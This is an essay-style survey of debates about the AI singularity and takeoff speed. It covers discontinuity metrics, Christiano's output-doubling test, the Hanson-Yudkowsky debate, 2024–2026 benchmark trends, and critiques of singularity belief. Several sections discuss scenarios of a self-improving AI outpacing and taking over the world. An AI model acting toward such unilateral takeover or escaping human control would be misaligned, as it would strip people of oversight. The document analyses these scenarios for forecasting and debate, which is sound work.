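If world growth became much faster over the next twenty years, the change might feel gradual to the people living through it, but on a chart of the last ten thousand years it would look like a vertical line, as the Industrial Revolution already does. Brooks's period and Vinge's event could be the same twenty years drawn on different scales. To tell the two views apart, we need a standard fixed in advance, and several people have proposed one.

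### Years of progress in one step

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI might develop, measures a jump by how many years early it came. In its made-up example, a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. Now somebody raises it to 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years, but it took five, so it came 95 years early. The group calls such a jump a discontinuity, and classes it as moderate if it came 10 to 100 years early and large if it came earlier than that. A discontinuity is "robust" if the earlier trend was so clear that no plausible extension of it would have reached the new point.

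*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) applied this to 38 trends, including the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It reported ten events that caused a large, robust jump in at least one trend. About a third of the trends contained such a jump. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so that share is at best an upper limit for technology in general.

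Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Before them, the best explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear bombs had about 4,500 times its power, which AI Impacts counts as roughly 7,000 years of progress in one step. But the group found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, so whether the bomb counts as a sudden break may depend on the measure.

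The result also depends on which curve the researchers extend. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes were growing exponentially, it came about 400 years early. But the researchers took their trend from the Royal Navy's largest warships, whose growth was closer to a hyperbola that reaches infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Shipbuilders had come within about a decade of a mathematical singularity, but by many measures nobody built a larger ship for the next forty years.

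Some jumps result from steady progress that crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes had been improving since 1903, but until 1919 none could cross the Atlantic without stopping, so their speed did not count towards the record for the crossing. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. In 1957 the first intercontinental missile cut the time needed to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace points out that someone who followed the progress of rockets could have predicted this. A sudden break can therefore be predictable, although Vinge's singularity is both sudden and unpredictable.

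Neither of the two AI trends in the study, the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018 and the error rate in the ImageNet contest, shows a jump of even ten years. A neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012 and started the present boom in AI. It was only a few years ahead of earlier results, so an innovation can change a field without standing out on its chart. More often, the researchers found a change of pace. The growth rate shifted sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a jump coincided with a shift.

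### Four years before one

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on world economic output. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. To double in four years, output has to grow by about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the present rate. A slow takeoff would therefore give people a few years of very fast growth as a warning before anything faster happened.

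By this standard, nearly all of economic history has been slow. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Impacts checked whether each doubling of world output in n years had followed an earlier doubling in 4n years or less. He found two apparent exceptions, neither of which was the Industrial Revolution. Both came before 3000 BC, in the first millennia of farming, for which the figures are very uncertain.

A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense is still extremely fast. A hyperbola like the one in the opening section doubles between eight and four years before its singularity, and later doubles in a single year, between two years and one year before it. Because the four-year doubling comes first, growth that runs to infinity on a fixed date counts as a slow takeoff. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar point by comparison with Mount Everest, where each point is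 close in height to its neighbours but the face is still very steep. The post discusses Tom Davidson's estimate that machines will go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

The test can also err in the opposite direction, by classing smooth growth as a fast takeoff. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, an online post, describes an AI industry that grows smoothly but is too small to affect world output until late in the process. Suppose the industry in Hanson's argument, which made up a thousandth of the economy, grows without any jump in technology while the rest of the economy grows by 3 per cent a year. If the industry triples every year, world output completes a four-year doubling about two months before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as slow. If the industry quadruples every year,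 the one-year doubling comes first and the takeoff counts as fast.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because people can usually build a worse version of a machine before they build a good one. He argues that a slightly worse superintelligence would change the world almost as much, so the great changes should begin before the best machine exists. Yudkowsky, who discussed this argument with him (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), expects growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He accepts that the final machine will have predecessors but thinks they may achieve very little. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to do so but was useless as a source of power. Similarly, chimpanzees have most of what is in a human brain but have made no progress towards reaching the Moon.

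Christiano had answered the example of the chimpanzees in his original essay. He argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness but companies will select machines for it, so the machines' usefulness should rise more smoothly. Over the last few years, companies have sold several generations of imperfect language models and people have found uses for each, which supports his argument. But ordinary growth today is no evidence against Yudkowsky, since he expects ordinary growth until the last moment. A four-year doubling would prove him wrong, but if none is coming, we will find that out too late for it to matter.

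World output may also be the wrong measure if the question is who holds power. By 1700 European states controlled the main ocean routes and much of the Americas, well before industry sped up world economic growth.

### One project or many

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a single project could leave everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts they exchanged in 2008 and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. In the live debate, they argued over whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first farmers and industrialists had. Yudkowsky said they would. He pictured a small team with a new insight building "a brain in a box in a basement", which then improves itself until it is more powerful than the rest of the world.

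Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team developed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, and used its own tools to improve them. Although this looked like an ideal start for a runaway lead, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and other people made fortunes from these technologies. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small ones, which a large community of builders and users gathers over time.

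Hanson also thought first movers had gained less with each great transition. Early humans displaced almost all their close relatives. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over land, and half from neighbours copying them. Industry gave northern Europe a large advantage, but Edinburgh, where he placed its beginnings, did not take over the world. He attributed the trend mainly to information leaking to competitors more easily than it used to.

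Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never changed the human brain, which did the designing. Science and writing help people think, but the brain has hardly changed since the invention of farming. A machine that rewrites its own program would improve the designer itself, so no earlier transition is a good guide to what would follow. He added that AI projects of the time shared little with one another, and compared them to species, which exchange genes only among their own members.

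Since 2011 the field has looked more like Hanson's picture. Companies build on the same published methods, hire each other's staff and release comparable models within months of one another. Their machines also need data centres that cost billions of dollars and are too large to hide in a basement. But this evidence comes from competition between companies run by people, while Yudkowsky's claim concerns what happens once a machine takes over the designing. A company that reached that point might keep its best system to itself. The leader's margin over its rivals is still useful to watch, because it should start to widen before anyone takes over the world, unless the whole process takes only days.

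### A jump in ability and a jump in effects

AI Impacts' chess ratings measure a machine's ability, while Christiano's test measures effects on the world. Either can change suddenly without the other doing so. A laboratory might build a superintelligence overnight, but its effects might take decades to spread. Or machines might improve gradually until they became slightly cheaper than people at some important job, and employers might then switch to them within a year.

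In Hanson's 1998 debate, Max More expected something like the first case. He doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level machines, since humans already have human-level intelligence and have not made themselves much cleverer. But his main argument was that, even if it did, the new mind would need money, materials and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. It would also have to run experiments and wait for the results. He expected change to speed up impressively, in what he called a "Surge", without becoming a singularity.

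As evidence, More cited computers, which businesses had used for decades before their productivity seemed to improve. His weakest assumption is that there would be few superintelligent machines. He himself wrote that their effect depends on how many there are and how far they outperform people. A program that works once can run on every suitable chip in the world, so the number could grow quickly.

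In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will be slow. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large changes. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the building of products, and the adoption and spread of those products through the economy. Each stage has its own speed, and the later ones depend on how fast people, organisations and laws can adapt. Factories gained little from electric motors for about forty years, until owners rebuilt them around the new machines. In one survey the essay cites, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

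Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption of AI is slowest where mistakes can kill. A hospital can't learn how a diagnostic program fails without trying it on patients, and it has to do so cautiously. This limit applies to a very capable machine too, because nobody can know it is reliable in practice until it has a record. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's full economic effects to take decades.

Later in 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo had founded, answered in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology". They argued that people had adopted language models unusually fast, often without waiting for an institution to approve. A doctor, for example, can ask a chatbot a question long before the hospital buys a program. They also thought that governments in an arms race would remove rules that slowed them. Most importantly, a company that automates its own research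 doesn't need customers to adopt anything, so machines could become far more capable while hospitals were still deciding whether to use an earlier version.

The reply refutes any claim that slow adoption must slow the technology itself. In AI research, the company that makes the tool is also the first to use it, and Anthropic's machines went from writing very little of its code to writing most of it in under a year and a half. Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about effects on the rest of the economy. Electric motors needed new factories. A machine that could do a whole job might need fewer changes around it, but few companies have tested this yet. Measuring the delay between when a machine can first do a job reliably and when machines do most of that job could settle the argument. If the delay is as long for a radiologist's work in 2030 as it was for electric motors, Narayanan and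 Kapoor are right.

### The record since 2024

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is the broadest measure of what machines can do. Its best score rose from 142.3 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1) to 167 in September 2026 (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. A later calculation gave a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024.

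By AI Impacts' test, progress sped up without a jump. Epoch's figures imply an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. At that rate, the 25 points gained since o1 would have taken a little over three years instead of 21 months. The gain came about a year and a half early, well short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. Since the speed-up, progress has been nearly linear.

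METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours.

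A measure of progress can fail just when people need it. METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, because its test set has too few long tasks to measure longer horizons reliably. The tests could not have distinguished a horizon of 20 hours from one of a month. An earlier correction to METR's method had also lowered the estimates for recent models by up to a fifth.

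The horizon also shows a weakness in measuring jumps in years. At one doubling every 196 days, ten years of progress is between 18 and 19 doublings, a factor of about 400,000. To count as a moderate discontinuity, a new model would have had to jump from 12 hours to more than two thousand working years. When a trend is already very steep, almost no change counts as a jump, even one that happens in a single week and that most people would call a singularity.

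ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to showing a sudden break. It is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the highest-scoring leading model got 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September. Whether progress was speeding up depends on the scale used to measure it.

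| Scale | March to July | July to September | Progress is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained per month | 7 | 24 | speeding up |
| Growth of the score per month | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold | slowing down |
| Growth of the odds per month | 3.1-fold | 2.7-fold | nearly steady |

The odds in the last row are the score divided by 100 per cent minus the score, so a score of 50 gives odds of 1. Statisticians often prefer this scale for tests with a ceiling because, even if ability improves at a constant rate, the score rises slowly near the bottom, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. A machine whose score passes through the middle in a few months will seem to have improved suddenly. The March figures are also uncertain, because ARC Prize first gave the best score as 0.37 per cent and later revised it. With the first figure, the score would have grown 80-fold by July instead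 of 60-fold.

Astra scored both 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent on the same benchmark on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information to the model and manages what it remembers. The lower score is the one to compare with earlier models, because ARC Prize used its standard harness, while the higher score relied on features that OpenAI had designed. Comparing 0.5 per cent with 99.9 per cent would greatly overstate how much the models themselves had improved. AI Impacts' test cannot settle the matter, because the benchmark is six months old and has no earlier trend to extend.

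World output, however, is still on course to take about 21 years to double, so neither of the intervals in Christiano's test has begun. By early September 2026, machines had gone from near failure to more than half marks on one reasoning test and had improved at a steady, fairly high rate on a broad index, but they had not clearly affected world output.

### Claims that it has already begun

In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). His reasons were that OpenAI had built systems "smarter than people in many ways" and that people were using them to do more work, including research on better AI. In his account, people come to see astonishing things as routine and then expect them as a minimum.

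Fortune (2025) took Altman's "event horizon" to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman's own claim was slightly weaker. He called researchers' use of AI tools to build better AI a "larval version" of self-improvement, and wrote that it is not the same as a machine rewriting its own code without help. His definition of the singularity is closer to Kurzweil's. He wrote that it "happens bit by bit", along an exponential that looks vertical ahead and flat behind but is "one smooth curve". Kelly had used the same property of exponentials to argue that the singularity is an illusion.

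Altman's singularity is much like Brooks's period, and he ends with the hope that people will pass through superintelligence "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully". But parts of the essay don't fit a smooth curve. He imagines machines that do a decade's worth of research in a month, which would be 120 times the present pace, and robots that build the factories that make more robots. If either happened soon, the change would be hard to call "gentle". His claim that the takeoff has started is also hard to test, because an exponential curve has no point that marks its start.

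Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, made a stronger claim. In January 2026 he wrote on his social network X, "We have entered the Singularity," and called 2026 the year of the singularity. He was replying to David Holz, the founder of the image-generating company Midjourney, who had said he finished more personal programming projects over Christmas than in the previous ten years. Musk did not define the term. Holz's example suggests that Musk meant a sudden rise in what one person can do with a machine, which is a real change but far less than the superhuman minds Good and Vinge described.

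A few weeks later, AI programs began posting messages to one another on a website called Moltbook, and Musk wrote that this was "just the very early stages of the singularity". This time he offered a scale, noting that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. The world is at an early stage on that scale, as it was in 1900.

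## Why the idea persuades, and whether it draws attention from present problems

Neither Altman nor Musk offered a test that could prove him wrong, yet both claims spread widely. In 2008 Nordmann asked how the singularity's advocates "have gotten away with it", and attributed their success to the way scientists now work. He also thought the idea does harm by drawing attention away from existing problems. Even a correct forecast could do that, so both complaints need evidence beyond any showing that the forecast is wrong.

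### Experts who must trust one another

Nordmann grants that part of the appeal is old, since people have always liked simple stories and hoped for much from technology. He thinks the position of experts is new. A chip with billions of transistors or the chemistry of a living cell is too complex for one discipline, so researchers from several fields study it together. Each would be sceptical of an extraordinary claim in their own field, or even indignant. But an electronics engineer can't check what a physiologist says about nerves, and both want to believe that their work will lead to something wonderful. As a result, he writes, "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes".

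He cites no surveys, named projects or figures. If he is right, we would expect specialists to doubt forecasts about their own field more than outsiders do. We would also expect members of mixed teams to challenge each other less than members of single-field teams do, and proposals that promise more to win more money than equally good ones that promise less.

The first of these predictions has some support. In a 1990 study of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the people who built the systems were less sure of their accuracy than the officials who relied on them.

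The Human Brain Project comes close to the kind of scheme Nordmann had in mind. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Commission chose the project, which combined neuroscience, computer engineering and robotics, for up to a billion euros in funding. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter against it the following year, and the project replaced its leadership. It ended in 2023, after spending about 600 million euros, without a simulated human brain. The case fits Nordmann's theory in that a large promise won the money and specialists were indignant about a claim in their own field. But the specialists also objected in public, which Nordmann thought scientists had little incentive to do, and a single case can't show how common such schemes are.

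Nordmann's explanation fits the intelligence explosion less well. If people believed in it because they trusted other disciplines, AI researchers should be the ones who doubt it. Yet Hinton and Bengio, who helped to invent the methods behind today's AI, were among the group that warned in 2026 about machines taking over AI research. They may be mistaken, but they are judging their own field. His explanation fits better when AI researchers make forecasts about medicine or the economy. The part about funding may also still apply, because some members of the group work for companies that use such forecasts to raise money.

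### From "if" to "then"

A year before the magazine article, Nordmann (2007) described in *If and Then* how people come to treat a remote possibility as needing attention now. He was writing about the ethics of nanotechnology, mainly about plans to make people immortal or to join minds to machines. He objects to sentences in which the speaker introduces a development as merely possible, then treats it as inevitable when stating a consequence that seems urgent.

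He quotes Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research against ageing, as seeing no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. From there, slightly expanded, the argument goes as follows:

1. If people could stop ageing, withholding the means might amount to murder.
2. Biomedical research might one day stop ageing.
3. So anyone who questions that research today is complicit in murder.

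Nordmann doesn't dispute the opening conditional. But the argument then drops the word "might", and its conclusion would follow only if the research were going to succeed within some relevant time. The philosopher Rebecca Roache, who replied to him in the same journal in 2008, points out that he doesn't attribute this conclusion to de Grey or anyone else. The example therefore illustrates the shortcut but doesn't show that anyone reasons this way.

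His other main example, which he attacked again in 2008, is the forecast that brain implants would match the speed of speech by 2020. It came from the draft minutes of a workshop. According to the minutes, this "might be achieved" if progress continued at a similar rate. Nobody at the workshop had to claim that it would continue, and the minutes record no doubt that it would. He thinks familiarity with Moore's law made the "if" sound like an assurance.

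Nordmann contrasts this with climate change. If warming continues, the sea may flood the Netherlands, but people responded by asking whether the trend was real, what caused it and whether anyone could stop it, rather than by working out an ethics for life under water. Those questions are about the present, and their answers determine whether the "if" deserves attention. Speculative ethics skips them, he argues, partly by confusing what the laws of nature allow with what people can build. The laws of nature allow Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, for instance, but people can't build it.

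He thinks skipping them matters because ethical concern is scarce. He wrote that while ethicists discussed machines that read thoughts, surgeons were already implanting electrodes that change patients' movements and moods, and engineers were filling buildings with radio tags and sensors that respond to the people inside. His priorities were right here, since tracking by phones and other everyday devices has become a far larger public issue than mind-reading.

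He also argued that questions about radically improved people make no sense, because nobody can imagine being something other than human. For example, he thinks nobody has a standpoint from which to judge whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi. Even if he is right, this has little bearing on Good's argument, since people can tell that a machine designs better chips than they do without imagining what it is like to be that machine.

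Nordmann's choice of AI examples has aged badly. One "if-and-then" on his list was that if machines act more and more on their own, legislators will have to change the criminal law to hold them responsible. In 2022 the European Commission proposed rules on who pays when an AI system causes damage, although these concerned companies, not the criminal responsibility of machines. Nordmann also criticised a 2006 essay in which Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann took this for an inference from "not certain" to "equally likely", and compared it with the demand that schools teach creationism because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution. But Bostrom asked readers to consider a possibility, which takes much less evidence than believing it. Twenty years after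 the essay, human-level AI by 2050 looks much more plausible than it did then.

### Unlikely but grave

Roache called the issue of speculation a red herring. In her view, ethicists should ask how much is at stake, which depends only partly on whether a scenario is current or likely. By ordinary cost-benefit analysis, even a very unlikely outcome is worth preparing for if it would be bad enough.

Suppose a disaster that would kill ten million people has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The expected loss is 10,000 lives. A research programme that reduced the chance by a tenth would save 1,000 lives on average, so it would be a better use of money than a programme of equal cost that was certain to save 300.

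Nobody can measure the chance, however. If it is one in 100,000, the same programme saves ten lives on average and the certain one is much better. A writer who imagines a terrible enough disaster can justify almost any spending with almost any guess at the chance. The calculation also assumes that work done today would reduce the risk. In 2007 nobody knew how engineers would build a thinking machine, so much of the ethical work on it might have been useless even if the danger was grave. Roache gives a good reason not to dismiss a scenario just because it is improbable, but anyone proposing work on it still needs a reason to think the work will help.

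She also argues, without relying on numbers, that if ethicists considered only existing problems, scientific progress would have no ethical guidance. A government has to decide whether to fund research before anyone knows what it will produce, and by the time the results cause trouble, it may be too late to choose differently. She notes that people's judgments of how likely something is depend partly on whether they would welcome it. A rule that admits only "likely" scenarios would let those preferences influence which scenarios are considered, without anyone examining them.

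The philosopher Armin Grunwald, who works on technology assessment, takes a middle position. He accepts speculation about future technology as long as those who speculate make clear what kind of knowledge they rely on and nobody presents the result as applied ethics. Applied ethics is meant to guide decisions, such as those of a hospital or a parliament, and this requires fairly reliable knowledge of the consequences. He calls the alternative "explorative philosophy", which examines what people mean by such visions, what the visions reveal about their view of human beings, and what anyone could know about the matter. For example, a debate about whether a digital copy of a voter should have a vote may show what people think a person is, even though it doesn't help an election official.

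Nordmann himself had allowed something close to this. He compared such visions with the evil demon that Descartes imagined deceiving his senses. Philosophers take the demon seriously enough to learn from it without believing in it.

In practice, it is hard to say when a subject stops being exploration and begins to need rules. Nordmann offers a usable test, which is whether a vision is used to justify research that somebody is paying for now. The test doesn't require judging how plausible the vision is. In 2007 few people were spending much money on machines that improve themselves, but OpenAI and Anthropic now are, so by Nordmann's test self-improving machines are a present problem.

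### A test of the distraction claim

The complaint about distraction became common in 2023, after well-known researchers and company heads warned that AI could cause human extinction. That June the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The essay *Big bang, low bar* answers them with a principle like Roache's, that the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it has to be to deserve attention. Neither side had much evidence about how such talk affects people's concern for present harms.

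Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans for Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3, all in the first half of 2024. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines, and a control group read nothing. The headlines covered existential threats for one group, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation for another, and AI's benefits for the third. ChatGPT had rewritten them from real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content differed.

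Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes are within ten years and how great their impact would be. The frightening headlines raised AI's rated capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. If the headlines distracted people from these harms, the numbers should be negative.

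| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*A dash marks a result that the paper does not give.*

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so some results were bound to look significant by chance, and they corrected for this. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 remained significant, and a rise is the opposite of what distraction would produce. The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. It did not recur in the larger Study 3, where the published figures imply that any fall was probably smaller than about 0.2 points. However, half the people in Study 2 were British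 and everyone in Study 3 was American, so the results don't rule out an effect found only in Britain.

In every group of Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible conclusion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which tested messages on 1,063 people to find ways to mobilise the public. They report that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health, and that campaigns built on extinction have not produced lasting engagement. They list "exponential growth bias", people's tendency to underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, as one of the obstacles. This suggests that most of the public is harder to persuade with exponential curves than Nordmann thought.

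The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from Hoes and Gilardi's experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes made a more cautious claim in a University of Zurich press release, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

She is right to be cautious, because the experiments measured the immediate effect of five headlines, and years of news coverage might work differently. Participants could also rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas a minister with time for one bill, or a foundation with one budget, has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did collect some rankings, which force a choice, but the results they report are ratings. And they tested whether frightening stories distract people, while Nordmann complained mostly about hopeful ones, such as those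 about immortality.

There is only scattered evidence on whether talk of extinction has drawn policy attention and money away from AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs, at a time when extinction was much in the news. At the British government's AI summit the following month, three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects connected with catastrophe. That same month, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work largely on AI's present effects. So attention to present harms did not collapse, but nobody knows how much more attention they would have received without the talk of extinction. A better test would track grants and parliamentary time in several countries that the debate reached at different times.

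### The comparison with religion

At the end of his 2008 article for the IEEE Spectrum special report, Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and repeated the novelist Ken MacLeod's joke that it is "the rapture for nerds". He also wrote that scientists and engineers should be helping with problems such as poverty and climate change instead of indulging in escapist fantasies.

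People who compare the singularity to religion may mean that the idea draws its appeal from religion, which is a claim about history and psychology. Or they may mean that its believers lack evidence. Either claim could be true without the other.

The historical claim has a good deal of support. Geraci and Robinson summarise Geraci's earlier argument that Kurzweil and Moravec borrow the structure of their forecasts from Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world. Both the forecasts and the religious texts divide the world in two. The forecasts separate body from mind, or hardware from software, and the slow, decaying body takes the place of the corrupt world that believers long to escape. The anthropologist Beth Singler found that openly atheist communities that set their rationality against religion still return to religious stories. A resemblance doesn't prove borrowing, since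 people may invent stories of sudden deliverance independently. But Kurzweil and Moravec grew up in a culture full of such stories, so some influence is likely.

The novelist and physicist David Brin, one of the thirteen who replied to Vinge in 1998, saw the singularity as part of a tradition of "techno-transcendentalism" that included Marxism, eugenics, the nuclear enthusiasm of the 1950s and the plans for space colonies of the 1970s. He wrote that clever people had put their faith in each of these, often with some contempt for the society around them. Yet Brin also thought a singularity highly likely, because weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save humanity. The alternative, he wrote, was "simply too awful to accept". That is a reason to hope for a singularity but not to expect one, so Brin's own argument is an example of the faith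 he described.

In a 2012 collection of essays on the singularity, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot tried to explain belief in it with terror management theory, which holds that people cope with the fear of death by clinging to beliefs that promise some kind of survival. The theory has since lost much of its support. Twenty-one laboratories repeated one of its classic experiments and reported in 2022 that they had found no effect. Proudfoot's explanation also fits Kurzweil, who expects people to live on by merging with machines, much better than it fits Vinge, who predicted the end of the human era.

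Proudfoot also argues, independently of her psychological explanation, that uploading a mind would not save anyone from death. Suppose a computer makes two exact copies of your mind. They can't both be you, because they are two, and nothing favours one over the other. If the computer makes only one, that copy has no better claim, since a second could just as well have existed. Some philosophers reply that it doesn't matter whether the copy is you, as long as it carries on your memories and plans. Even if Proudfoot is right, machines could still become far more intelligent than people, and she says that her psychological explanation does not show the singularity to be false.

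An idea's origins cannot show that it is false. In 1931 the Belgian priest Georges Lemaître proposed that the universe had begun as a single atom. Some physicists distrusted the proposal because it sounded like the Book of Genesis, but later measurements supported the idea of a hot, dense beginning. The origin of a belief does affect how much other people's confidence counts as evidence. If many people would believe in a coming transformation whether or not one was on its way, the number of believers is not evidence for or against it. Sandberg had a more practical worry in 1998, that people who see the singularity as destiny come to feel helpless and stop asking what they could do about it.

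In the same 2012 collection, Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues compared the singularity with the miracles of Christianity, since both are weighty, unseen and remote in time. Belief in such an event could rest on a strict deduction or on observations, and they argued that the singularity's believers have neither. They concluded that these believers are fideists, people who believe on faith, but not that the singularity won't happen.

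They argue in part that Chalmers's first premise, that people will create human-level AI, is not certain. If human brains could perform computations that no ordinary computer can, programs might never match them. That is true, but few scientists think brains can do this, and almost no forecast is certain. Vinge replied that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics. People who plan for an uncertain future consider several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is coming true.

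Bringsjord and his colleagues also complained that enthusiasts never explain how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence. Vinge offered a minimum standard, which was a machine that passes a demanding Turing test and is then run much faster. Bringsjord's group suggested a different milestone, writing a program from a mathematical description of a simple function, which language models have since passed.

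The charge that belief in the singularity rests on faith was fairer in 2012 than it is now. Economists have since tried to measure whether better software speeds up its own improvement, and although their estimates disagree, anyone can check and dispute them. A person who reads those estimates and gives an intelligence explosion a 20 per cent chance is not relying on faith. But there is still no measurement that supports being certain the singularity will come in 2045.
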